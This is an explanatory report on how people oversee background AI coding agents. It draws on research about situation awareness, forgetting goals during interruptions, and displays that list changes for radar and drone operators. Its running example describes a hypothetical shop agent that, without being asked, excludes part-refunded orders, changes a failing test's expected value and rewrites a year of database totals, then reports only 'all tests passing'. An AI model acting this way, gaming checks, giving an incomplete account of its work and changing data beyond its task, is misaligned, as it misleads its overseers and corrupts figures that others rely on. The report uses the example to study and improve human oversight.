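# Understanding what a background AI agent did while you were away

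## What a supervisor does not know when a background agent finishes

A background agent is an AI agent that works on a task while the person who assigned it does something else. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent can take one instruction, work for forty minutes and leave behind a set of edited files. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sees from its business customers, while fields such as customer service, sales and finance each account for a small share.

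A supervisor who returns to finished work has to decide whether to accept it without having seen it done. Often they have also been working on something else and no longer clearly remember what they originally wanted.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose a manager at an online shop notices that the monthly sales report counts refunded orders twice. She tells an agent to fix the error and make sure the code passes its tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. Then she leaves for a meeting. Everything from her instruction to the agent's last message is one run.

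The agent is a language model with ordinary software around it. The model reads the instruction and produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to search the files for the word "refund". The software carries out the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another call, perhaps to open a file, change a line or run the tests, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Baumann and colleagues' collection of 6,000 coding sessions, which contains more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 a session.

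Some of those calls may start other agents. In the shop's case, the main agent, or orchestrator, starts two subagents, one to look for other pages that use the same sales total and one to write new tests. Subagents can work at the same time but often take turns. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared three coding agents and found that OpenAI's Codex creates subagents early and often, but in many of its runs no two are active at once. Each subagent sends its results to the orchestrator, and the manager may never see that exchange.

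Partway through, the agent finds that some customers returned only part of an order, a case the instruction did not cover. It drops those orders from the sales total entirely. An existing test now fails because it checks for the old total, so the agent changes the number in the test. It then runs a script that recalculates the last twelve months of totals in the shop's database. The tests pass, and the final message reads, in effect, "refund error fixed, all tests passing".

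Dropping the part-refunded orders was a consequential decision. A consequential decision is one the agent makes on its own, which changes the result or what it means, and which the manager might have made differently.

The run leaves several records. The software around the model, not the model itself, writes the action log, which lists every tool call. The trace is the step-by-step display that a product shows to a person, usually a mix of actions, screenshots and the agent's running commentary. The completion summary is the final message, which the model writes. The diff is a line-by-line comparison of the files before and after the work. The last record is the changed state of everything the run affected, including things outside those files. The twelve recalculated months are in a database that the diff doesn't cover, so a manager who reads every line of the diff won't find them there,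 but the action log contains the command that changed them.

Attribution means working out from these records which agent took an action or caused an outcome, such as whether the orchestrator or a subagent changed the old test. Provenance means the recorded links from an output back to the actions, sources and decisions that produced it.

### How common such runs are, and how long they last

On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, a pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started over 40 percent of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* reports that GitHub attributes the year's surge in activity to better models and to agents that can run for days and coordinate with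 one another. An agent's pull request does not prove that the developer was away, because they may have watched the agent work.

Anthropic timed turns in its coding agent, Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the roughly three months to early January 2026. On this measure, most use of agents was still back-and-forth, and long unwatched runs were rare but getting longer. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner, and its data stop in early 2026.

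*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of its own agent, Codex, used an automated classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced human. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent. The agent's running time can differ from these estimates, but the study notes that long tasks can keep an agent busy for minutes or hours, so users can start a second task before the first ends. In one week of June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once, compared with 10.7 percent of users inside OpenAI, where 28.6 percent had five or more working at some point.

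OpenAI's staff are an extreme case, since they have no usage limits and share a good deal of know-how. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August the company's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. Even there, a human had to step in on more than half of the jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, so jobs of that size still need someone who knows enough about them to intervene.

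### Three levels of knowing

The term situation awareness, from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), helps define how much a supervisor needs to know. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, defines it as perceiving the elements in one's environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status in the near future. These three parts, called levels, fit the shop manager's problem quite well.

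Level 1 covers the changes made. The agent edited the code behind the report, altered one expected number in a test, and overwrote twelve months of stored totals.

Level 2 is what the changes mean for her goal. Refunds no longer count twice, as she asked. But the report now counts no sales from a customer who bought ten items and returned one, so it is still wrong, in a different way.

Level 3 is what will happen if she accepts the work. The finance department will close the quarter on figures that are too low. The altered test now checks for the wrong total, so it will fail when someone next calculates sales correctly, and that person may well restore the error to make the test pass.

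Endsley developed the idea for aircraft and other systems that keep changing while the operator thinks. A finished run mostly stays the same, so for a returning supervisor the third level is about what will happen if they approve it. A supervisor can also reach one level without reaching the next. The manager could read the diff, see that a condition on orders had changed, and so reach level 1 for that line without realising how the change affects the total.

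### Measuring knowledge and measuring confidence

The standard way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. An experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment and asks the person specific questions about the current situation, such as how high the aircraft is and which other aircraft is closest. The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. The reference entry *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that people asked after the simulation ends have forgotten things, and they reconstruct and over-generalise. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley ran two studies on whether the interruptions disrupt the task and did not find the technique intrusive.

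An easier method is to ask people how aware they felt, but people can't report gaps they haven't noticed, and how well the task turned out tends to influence their answers. The shop manager, having read the final message and seen that the tests pass, might honestly rate her awareness six out of seven and still be unable to say what happened to the part-refunded orders.

Salmon and colleagues' *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* compared freeze-and-question scores with ratings and interviews after the trial, using the same planning task. Only the freeze-and-question scores had a statistically significant correlation with how well people performed. The three methods also did not correlate significantly with each other, which suggested to the researchers that they were measuring different things. A missing correlation in one experiment on one task is weak evidence by itself. But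 *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, also found that questioning techniques, especially SAGAT, had the most extensive evidence of validity, although it found complaints that they are awkward to use.

A finished run cannot be paused to test what the supervisor knows, but a researcher could let someone review the work, take the records away, and ask questions whose answers are in the action log. This would be slightly unfair to a supervisor who knows where to look and does not bother to memorise, so it makes sense to count the errors people catch as well. Either test can contradict a questionnaire, because users may say that a new display leaves them feeling better informed without judging the work more accurately.

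### Out of the loop

Long before language models, researchers noticed that people who run automated systems are bad at taking over when the automation fails. They called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored knowledge. After the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. The amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who watch a machine choose a route don't take in their surroundings the way they would if they were choosing it themselves.

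Endsley and Kiris's participants were at the controls, while the manager was in a meeting and processed nothing, so the explanation should apply even more strongly to her. Endsley and Kiris also list complacency and wandering attention as possible causes, but these apply less well because they are failings of someone who is supposed to be watching, and she had arranged not to watch. The experiment also measured how quickly participants made decisions after a failure, which matters less for her because she can usually take her time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper rather than an experiment, extends the finding to people who oversee AI agents. It stresses that a run generates a large amount of material (reasoning text, tool choices, plans, exchanges between components) faster than anyone can review it. A manager who comes back later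 doesn't have to keep up with the agent, but she still has all of the material to read.

A supervisor who is away also loses the chance to step in. In Anthropic's data, experienced Claude Code users let it act without approval in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for newer users. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which someone who has left the room cannot do. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, call review after the event asynchronous oversight, and note that it delays correction. The delay often does little harm, since the manager can reject the code. Anthropic's automated estimate is that only 0.8 percent of agent actions appear irreversible, but anyone who opened the sales report during the manager's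 meeting has already seen the new totals.

### Forgotten context and unseen events

The manager does not know about the part-refunded orders because she was away. She has also lost track of some things she knew before she left. When she typed the instruction, she knew that the finance department counts a part-refunded order at its reduced value, and she meant to check the March figures by hand. After an hour on another subject, some of this has faded. Memory for goals decays during an interruption, and one measurable effect is the resumption lag, the time between returning to a task and taking the first useful action on it.

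She once knew these things, so a cue such as her own instruction or a scribbled note may bring them back. But the agent's choices were never in her memory, so she has to learn them from the records or from the state of the files and the database.

People easily confuse forgetting what an agent did with never having known. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who run several coding agents side by side, asked participants how far they agreed that "After returning to a session, it is hard to recall what was previously accomplished." A person could agree because they had forgotten work they followed closely last week, or because the agent did the work while they were at lunch and they never saw it. A reminder would help only in the first case.

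The losses also make each other worse. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on the information an operator can acquire and interpret. The manager cannot study every step, so she looks for the ones that matter, but she has half forgotten the goals that determine which those are. If she has forgotten the finance department's rule, the step that dropped the part-refunded orders will look like any other line in the log, and she may miss it.

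## What people forget while they are away from a task

When the shop manager returns, they may not remember the finance department's rule on part-refunded orders. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) presents a model of this kind of forgetting that many later studies of interruption have used.

Altmann and Trafton define a goal as a mental representation of an intention to accomplish a task, reach some state of the world or take some action. Earlier theories often assumed that people keep goals in a special store called a stack, which works like a pile of trays. The newest goal sits on top, and when a person finishes it, the one underneath is still intact. Altmann and Trafton argue that psychologists adopted the stack as a convenience and then came to believe in it. In their model, goals are ordinary memories, so people forget them and mix them up as they do other memories.

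### How a goal fades and comes back

In Altmann and Trafton's model, every memory has a level of activation, which rises when a person uses the memory and falls as time passes. When people ask themselves what they were doing, they recall whichever goal is most active. Old goals fade gradually, so a new one has to compete with them. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. To raise a new goal above that level, a person has to concentrate on it for a second or two. Concentrating for much longer makes the goal so strong that it gets in the way of later ones.

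Once the manager is in her meeting, she forms new goals, and these are fresher than the one about the sales report. She needs a cue to bring the older goal back to mind. A cue is something she sees or thinks of that is linked to the goal and so adds to its activation. In the model, a link forms only when she attends to the cue and the goal at about the same time, so she has to notice the cue before she leaves and again when she returns. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* applies the same mechanism to things people mean to do later, like the manager's plan to check the March figures by hand.

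A cue also works better if it is linked to few other goals. By that reasoning, a "task complete" notification is a poor cue for someone who gets twenty a day.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model against data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs and often have to put off one move until they have made several others. Players might postpone a goal for five to ten seconds. The paper extends the model to phone calls and other everyday interruptions only as a suggestion for future experiments.

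### Five minutes and eight hours

The paper's formula for activation, leaving out the effect of cues, is

m = ln(n / √T)

where m is the activation of the goal, n is the number of times the person has retrieved it, T is the time since she first formed it (in seconds here), and ln is the natural logarithm. Concentrating on a goal makes n grow quickly and raises m. When she turns to something else, n stays still while T keeps growing, and m falls.

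Suppose the manager concentrates on the finance department's rule for two seconds before she leaves. At the model's assumed rate of one retrieval every tenth of a second, n is 20 and activation reaches ln(20 / √2), or about 2.65. If she then doesn't think of the rule at all, activation falls to ln(20 / √300), or about 0.14, after five minutes and to ln(20 / √28,800), or about −2.14, after eight hours. Zero is the threshold below which she can't retrieve a memory unless a cue raises its activation. The rule drops below zero after 400 seconds, a little under seven minutes. For activation to still be at zero after eight hours, she would need about 170 retrievals, which would take 17 seconds of concentration.

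Activation falls by about 2.5 units in the first five minutes and by about 2.3 more over the rest of the eight hours. So a manager who comes back from a long meeting may need a reminder almost as much as one who comes back the next morning.

The eight-hour figure, however, is an extrapolation. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) notes that the formula seems to fit behaviour reasonably well for up to a few tens of seconds, so even five minutes is outside that range. For longer periods, the paper suggests the fuller equation behind the formula, which weights each past retrieval by its age. That makes almost no difference here, because the manager's twenty retrievals are all practically the same age by the time she returns. The assumptions are a bigger problem. The decay rate is a conventional default, not based on data from a working day, and people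 do think about unfinished work over lunch, which raises n. By eight hours, only the general shape of the curve seems worth trusting.

### Seconds lost in the laboratory

Trafton and colleagues tested whether a moment to prepare for an interruption shortens the resumption lag. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned tank missions on a computer, choosing fuel and ammunition for each tank. Ten times in each 20-minute session, the software switched them for about 30 seconds to another task, classifying objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or neutral. Eight participants saw a warning eight seconds before each switch, with the keyboard and mouse frozen until it happened, while the other nine got no warning. When participants returned to the tank task, the cursor was always in the corner of the screen and no window was active, so they couldn't use either to find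 their place.

Participants talked aloud throughout, so the researchers could count how often they prepared. Participants who got a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't. When participants prepared, 62 percent of their remarks were about what to do next, such as cutting a tank's ammunition to get under its weight limit. The rest reviewed facts from before the interruption. Most of the remarks (79 percent) referred to something visible on the screen.

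In the first session, the warning saved people about four seconds when they resumed. By the second session, the two groups no longer differed significantly, because those without a warning had become faster. With only 17 people, a small remaining difference could easily go undetected. The eight-second warning also takes longer than the four seconds it saves, as Trafton and colleagues acknowledge, although their model suggests that a warning of one or two seconds would work just as well.

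In the first experiment of *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008), 12 students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the computer switched them to following a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their first click after returning, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted work, and they took longer to resume after longer interruptions.

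The second experiment went up to 58 seconds. The lag rose steeply at first and began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds, and the researchers fitted this curve to the averages:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(length of the interruption in seconds)

The students also made more mistakes after longer interruptions. About 2 percent of their first clicks were out of their usual order after a 3-second interruption, compared with about 10 percent after 38 or 58 seconds. The levelling off may explain why an earlier study by Gillie and Broadbent found no harm from interruptions of either 30 seconds or nearly three minutes, though that study also used a cruder measure than the resumption lag.

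In their third experiment, Monk and colleagues gave 36 students one of three kinds of interruption. Those who looked at a blank screen resumed in 1.32 seconds, those who followed the aeroplane in 1.61, and those who had to compare each letter they heard with the one before in 1.79. Each extra second away added about 39 milliseconds to the time the letter group took to resume, and 11 for the blank-screen group. Monk and colleagues think comparing letters left people no spare attention for rehearsing their place. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) used a different puzzle and also found that people took longer to retrieve a goal after longer and more complex interruptions. A manager who spends the agent's run in a difficult meeting is more like the letter group than the blank-screen group.

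Monk and colleagues say they can conclude nothing about interruptions longer than a minute. If their curve held for eight hours, the lag would be about three seconds. That might be enough time to find the next button on a video recorder, but it seems far too short for real work.

### Programmers returning to their own code

Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, collected in 2005. They treated any gap of 15 minutes or more in the programming software as the end of a session. They measured the edit lag, the time from the start of a session to the first change in the code. That change came within a minute in only 10 percent of sessions with any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30 percent.

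For 12 of the programmers, the recordings also showed how they moved around the code. They made their first change without looking anywhere else in only 7.5 percent of sessions. Usually they visited between 2 and 12 places first, averaging seven. In 17 percent of sessions they went back to the block of code they had last edited, and in about a third of those sessions they were editing again within a minute. For the other 73 programmers, the recordings showed how often they used written records. They looked at a task list in 9 percent of sessions, a list of errors in another 9 percent, and the history of past changes before editing in 4 percent.

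Edit lag probably overstates what people forget. The recordings don't show whether a programmer is resuming an old task or starting a new one, and a programmer who makes no edits for half an hour may be looking for a bug, so Parnin and Rugaber treat their figures as an upper bound.

*Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) reports a survey of 371 programmers, who relied heavily on notes kept in several different places. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which programmers resumed interrupted tasks with either their notes alone or one of two automatic records of their earlier activity. One record summarised the activity and the other listed it in order. The records also differed in whether they showed the names of parts of the program or snippets of code.

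Programmers with either record completed their tasks at twice the rate of those with notes alone. The two records worked about equally well, but the programmers strongly preferred the one that showed code snippets in order. It's unclear whether they liked the order or the snippets, because that record had both.

### When someone else did the work

All these people were returning to their own unfinished work. In the model, a cue raises the activation of a memory that already exists, but the manager has no memory of what the agent did. Rule, Tabard and Hollan found in *Using Visual Histories to Reconstruct the Mental Context of Suspended Activities* that people who looked at small images of their own past screens could reconstruct their earlier thinking in detail. Images from the agent's run might look similar, but the manager would be seeing them for the first time, so there would be no memory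 for them to cue.

DeLine and Parnin's doubled success rate therefore doesn't carry over directly. A list of an agent's actions could still help, but it would do so by giving the supervisor new information, which is closer to what operators need after missing events on a monitoring display. The edit lag has no clear counterpart either, because a supervisor who approves a change within two seconds of sitting down may not have looked at it. There is also little reason to expect the practice effect that Trafton and colleagues found, since their participants spent an hour switching between the same two tasks.

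In a 2010 paper listed in Sciweavers' *task resumption* index, Dario Salvucci objected that theories of resumption had treated it almost exclusively as a matter of memory, when in many kinds of work people reconstruct the context. The programmers who visited seven places before editing were probably both remembering and reconstructing. The manager can also reconstruct the context by reading the code and the report, but she has to work out someone else's reasoning as well as recover her own.

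The research applies most directly to the manager's own intentions. She can prepare in the moments before she leaves, much like the eight seconds in the tank experiment, except that she decides how long they last. Trafton and colleagues' participants mostly prepared by deciding on something they would do next, and tied it to something on the screen. The manager could do the same by writing "check March by hand; part-refunded orders count at reduced value", along with the number of one order that she knows the report counted twice. The order number should make a good cue because it has links to little else, and she can also look it up in the new report.

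None of these experiments tested such a note with an AI agent, so this is an inference. The note should help only if the manager sees it when she comes back, which is a reason to keep it beside the results rather than in a notebook. It also matters more for her than for an interrupted programmer, who finds the code as she left it, because an agent may have rewritten the lines that would have reminded the manager of her plan. Notes also have drawbacks. Parnin and Rugaber mention earlier research in which written notes helped people remember but left them with fewer contextual details than mental notes did. In DeLine and Parnin's experiment, notes alone did worse than the automatic records. But those records covered what the programmers themselves had done, whereas a log of the agent's actions will not contain a rule that the manager never typed.

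### Waits of a few minutes

Many absences are short. The median turn in Claude Code, about 45 seconds, is within the range Monk and colleagues tested. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied waits of seconds to a few minutes, which they call micro-waits. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents regularly, most of them several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder, but most found the trace hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media, where they sometimes spent longer than they intended.

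In the laboratory, the students could give the second task their whole attention until the computer switched them back, but an agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. One participant said a task might take five seconds or an hour. Someone who switches to other work therefore has to monitor the agent as well, which leaves less attention for rehearsing the original goal.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own. Using the conversation and the agent's work so far, it points out choices the agent has made without being asked and suggests directions to explore. Sixteen people used agents, with and without Sidecar, to build a web application and generate a video. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from the task while waiting and reported feeling less scattered and more involved in the agent's work, though feeling involved is weak evidence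 that they understood the work better. More usefully, Sidecar helped them notice decisions they had left out of their instructions and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished output. It could have reminded the shop manager of the finance department's rule while the agent was still working. Participants also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. They found suggestions that looked too many steps ahead especially tiring.

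## Lists of changes and replays on monitoring displays

A note in the manager's own words can remind her what she knew before her meeting, but it can't cover what the agent did during the meeting. Naval radar operators have a similar problem when they look back at a screen after the aircraft on it have moved. In the early 2000s, researchers at Pacific Science & Engineering Group, a company in San Diego, began testing displays that might help operators catch up. The US Office of Naval Research paid for some of the work.

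### Change blindness

People often fail to notice changes in things they are looking at, which psychologists call change blindness. In a typical experiment, participants see two pictures of the same scene, separated by a short blank screen. One prominent object differs, yet finding it takes time and effort. A change normally produces a brief flicker or movement that draws the eye, but people miss this signal when a blank screen hides it or when they are looking away.

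Anyone who misses the flicker has to compare the scene with their memory of it. St. John and Smallman (2006) argue in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that this often fails because people store only the details they need at the time. On a radar screen, they also have to work out which aircraft is which, since the one now near the coast may not be the one that was out at sea two minutes ago. The manager's sales report is easier to read than a radar screen, but it also shows only the current figures. Unless she remembers the old total for March, she has no reason to think the agent has replaced it.

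Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tracked participants' eyes during a simulated naval mission and found that participants missed some changes they had looked at directly. The researchers think that people with several jobs to do may have too little attention left to notice a change.

St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for the interruption, remembering what one was doing, finding out what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. Research on resumption lag mostly covers the first two stages. In those experiments, the tank mission or the video recorder stayed as the participant had left it, so there were no changes to find.

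### A list of changes linked to the map

Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* reviews two experiments in which the situation changed while people were interrupted. In the earlier one, undergraduates watched a map showing either 13 or 40 aircraft in the airspace around their own ship. They had to find and identify the most threatening changes as quickly as possible, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic.

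With a plain map, comparable to what Navy operators had at the time, participants correctly identified only 34 percent of the critical changes. Smallman and St. John compared it with three displays on which software detected the changes:

- a fixed list beside the map, giving the time and nature of each change in the order they happened;
- the same list, plus a red circle on the map around each aircraft that had changed;
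- CHEX, short for Change History EXplicit, a list that participants could sort by time, aircraft or type of change, and in which clicking a row highlighted that aircraft on the map.

The fixed list was better than the plain map, but adding circles didn't help further. The circles all looked the same, so they cluttered the map without showing what an aircraft had done or which one to check first. CHEX did best. With 40 aircraft on the map, people identified changes 80 percent faster with CHEX than with the plain map, and 40 percent faster than with the circles. The gap is smaller in St. John and Smallman's later account, where the circles took 29 percent more time than CHEX, perhaps because that figure isn't limited to the crowded map.

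The fixed list and CHEX contained the same changes, so the difference must come from what people could do with them. Suppose an aircraft leaves its air lane, speeds up and then turns towards the ship. On the fixed list, a dozen other rows might separate those three changes, and a participant who noticed one still had to search the map for the aircraft. Sorting by aircraft puts the three rows together, which makes the threat much easier to see, and linking removes the need to search the map. The experiment introduced sorting and linking together, so it can't show how much each helped.

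The shop's agent also made related changes to the code, a test and the database. In a log sorted by time, dozens of other tool calls could separate these changes. A display that linked them would help the manager see that they belong together, and some newer tools for viewing agent runs try to do this.

### Replaying what people missed

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) describes the later experiment, which tested whether watching a speeded-up recording helps people catch up. The 35 participants came from online adverts, local universities and the researchers' own company. Each monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute sessions, with an average of 36 significant changes per session. Significant changes included an unidentified aircraft coming within a certain distance of the ship, suddenly losing altitude or leaving its air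 lane.

The screen went blank without warning five times in each session, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes. Participants rated their workload while the aircraft kept moving. To report a change, they had to select the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed, such as its speed.

Each participant used one of five displays.

| Display | What it added to the map | Significant changes reported |
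|---|---|---|
| Plain map | Nothing | About 60 percent |
| Basic replay | A replay at 20 times normal speed, starting from the last interruption | About 60 percent |
| Replay with markers | The same replay, with a red triangle and a popping sound at each change | Nearly 80 percent |
| Live markers | Red triangles that stayed on the live map until the participant reported the change | All but a few |
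| CHEX | A list of changes linked to the map | 100 percent |

Basic replay didn't help people find more changes, and it slowed them down. Participants using it reported only about half of the changes that happened during an interruption, and they took an average of 32 seconds to report one, not counting the interruption itself. Participants took 23 seconds with the plain map and 10 seconds with CHEX.

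One problem with a replay is that it shows changes without pointing them out. At 20 times normal speed, a two-minute interruption lasts six seconds, during which five or six of about 50 moving aircraft do something important. People can miss those changes for the same reasons they miss them live. The real aircraft also keep moving while a participant watches the replay, so it in effect lengthens the interruption, as St. John and Smallman point out.

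The replay's markers disappeared when it ended, so participants had to remember which aircraft had carried one. Participants with live markers didn't have to remember and missed few changes, but they made more wrong reports than any other group. A red triangle showed only that something about the aircraft had changed, and participants often guessed what. Each CHEX row named the aircraft and described the change, and people using it made the fewest errors. The rows stayed in time order throughout this experiment, so sorting can't explain the result.

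A screen recording of an agent's run would have some of the same weaknesses. The manager would see the agent drop the part-refunded orders, but she would have to recognise the importance of that edit as it went past among dozens of others. Replay left the radar watchers worse off than having no tool at all. That is unlikely to happen to the manager, because she could pause the recording and nothing else would be happening in the meantime.

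### Confidence and ease

Participants in the arithmetic experiment overestimated how easily they would see changes. Those who used the plain map later lowered their ratings of how well they could do the task by 26 percent, while those who used CHEX raised theirs. St. John and Smallman say participants also underestimated how much automatic detection would help them. If the shop manager is like these participants, she may see little need for a list of changes until she has worked without one and learned what she missed.

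People kept using replay despite poor results. They used the basic version 31, 34 and 31 times in the three sessions, or about six times per interruption, and the version with markers even more. Heavy use of a feature is therefore not good evidence that it works. St. John and colleagues attribute the heavy use to what they call naïve realism, a misplaced faith in displays that look like the real thing. Participants may also have kept using replay because they had no other tool.

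Ratings of effort can be just as misleading. Participants with live markers and those with CHEX reported a lower workload than everyone else, even though the marker group made the most errors. The task may have felt easy to the marker group because they were guessing.

### A perfect list of changes

CHEX's score of 100 percent depended on software that made no mistakes. Smallman and St. John say they studied only how to present changes, not how to detect them. In the replay experiment, the researchers decided in advance which changes were significant, and CHEX listed them all. The researchers scored participants against the same definition, so anyone who worked through every row would get full marks. The experiment was a fair test of whether people can use a correct list quickly, but it did not test what happens when the list omits something important.

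The rules for aircraft can be simple. An operator might care about an aircraft only when it drops below 10,000 feet, and software can check for that. St. John and Smallman call such rules trip wires, and say that designers can often work out a useful set by studying the task. They also acknowledge automation's familiar problems of trust and reliability.

Some trip wires would work for an agent's run as well. Software could easily flag any command that writes to the shop's database, or any edit that changes the expected result of an existing test. The agent's choice to drop part-refunded orders would be harder to flag. In the code it is an ordinary change to a condition, and it matters only because of a finance department rule that the manager didn't include in her instructions. The software would have to flag the change without having that rule. If it missed the change, a manager who trusted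 the list might not read the code, and would then be less likely to find the error than if she had.

The researchers who designed CHEX ran both experiments themselves, and a different group got a less favourable result. Vallières and colleagues, at Université Laval in Quebec, rebuilt CHEX in their own simulation of a frigate's control room. Fifty-one students, 25 of them with CHEX, judged how threatening each aircraft was and scheduled missile strikes against hostile ones. They also had to notice when an aircraft that had seemed harmless became a threat. The students with CHEX missed more of these changes than those without it and reported a higher workload. CHEX did help in a further experiment, where participants only had to report changes, as in the designers' studies.

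Vallières and colleagues suggest that the list gave people who already had too much to do one more thing to watch. A manager reviewing one finished run is more like the participants who only had to report changes. If she is also answering messages and instructing two other agents, she is more like the students on the frigate, and a list of changes might make things worse.

The absences in the designers' experiments were also short, at two minutes or less. *Measuring the after effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) tested interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes and found that the harm on a monitoring task did not increase linearly with their length, so it is risky to extend any of these figures to a forty-minute run. But a longer absence leaves more changes to find, which probably strengthens the case for some kind of list.

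### Catching up on a team's messages

St. John and Smallman also describe a version of CHEX for people supervising a team on a mission. Much of what such a supervisor misses arrives as messages, which resemble an agent's run more than dots on a map do. Instead of the table, this version had a row of small icons, each showing a message's sender, time, and topic. Participants who were asked what had happened during an interruption found the answers more easily with the icons than by searching chat messages or notes written on the map.

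The original design of CHEX keeps details off the map until the user clicks on a row, but for supervisors who had just come back, showing new messages on the map straight away worked better, as long as older ones stayed hidden. St. John and Smallman suggest that clutter does less harm at that moment because catching up is the person's main task. By the same reasoning, a returning manager might do better if the agent's main changes are already open than if she has to click a "details" button to see them.

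### Event timelines for drone supervisors

Supervising drones is more like supervising agents than watching a radar screen is, because drones follow their own plans and the supervisor steps in when a plan no longer fits the situation. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier et al., 2006), nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. Six times, they went to another room and spent about two minutes looking up places on an online map.

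Some of the students had a timeline with a bookmark icon for each event, such as the appearance of a dangerous area on a drone's route. Clicking a bookmark showed the map as it was at that moment. Others had the same timeline and could also replay any stretch of time at about ten times normal speed. The rest had neither the timeline nor the replay, but all the students had a message history with critical events in red.

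Scott and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly the three groups recovered. Students with a timeline detected 90 percent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 percent for those without, which the researchers describe as a trend. They also report that the timelines led to significantly better decisions in simple situations, where only one action would solve the problem. But the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the timelines had no effect) was 0.102, just above the limit of 0.1 they had chosen and well above the usual 0.05. In complex situations, where several actions would work but one was best, the timelines made no detectable difference to decisions. With nine people in three groups, the study could have missed anything but a very large effect.

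The students' comments about the timeline may be more useful than the statistics. Several found it cluttered. They relied on the bookmarks for threats and targets, because their job was to hit targets on time and keep the drones safe. They used the bookmarks for routine changes in a drone's status only when the researchers asked them to list everything that had happened. Scott and colleagues recommend including only events that are relevant to the supervisor's goals. For the shop's agent, that would mean leaving out the file searches and keeping the few steps that affected the sales total.

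*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) reports an experiment in which 12 participants each played a mission commander in charge of three simulated drone operators who were clearing the way for a convoy. Three large wall screens displayed the mission, and the commander gave orders from a tablet. For six participants, the tablet also displayed a timeline of important events. Each participant left the room three times to spend a minute on a paper exercise, such as a logic puzzle. Technical faults and differences in how the mission had unfolded made the data from the third interruption unusable, which left one simple and one complex decision per person.

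The timeline had no significant effect on recovery time or decision accuracy. Everyone chose the best action in the simple situation. In the complex one, three of the six people with the timeline did so, compared with one of the six without it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Wan and colleagues' recovery times are even harder to interpret. In the complex situation, participants with military training took an average of 36 seconds to act with the timeline and 11 seconds without it. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) presents this 25-second gap as the timeline's general effect on military participants, but in the simple situation those with the timeline were about nine seconds faster. The tables list only five participants as military, so one slow person could account for much of the gap. For the civilians,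 the timeline made a difference of only a second or two in either situation.

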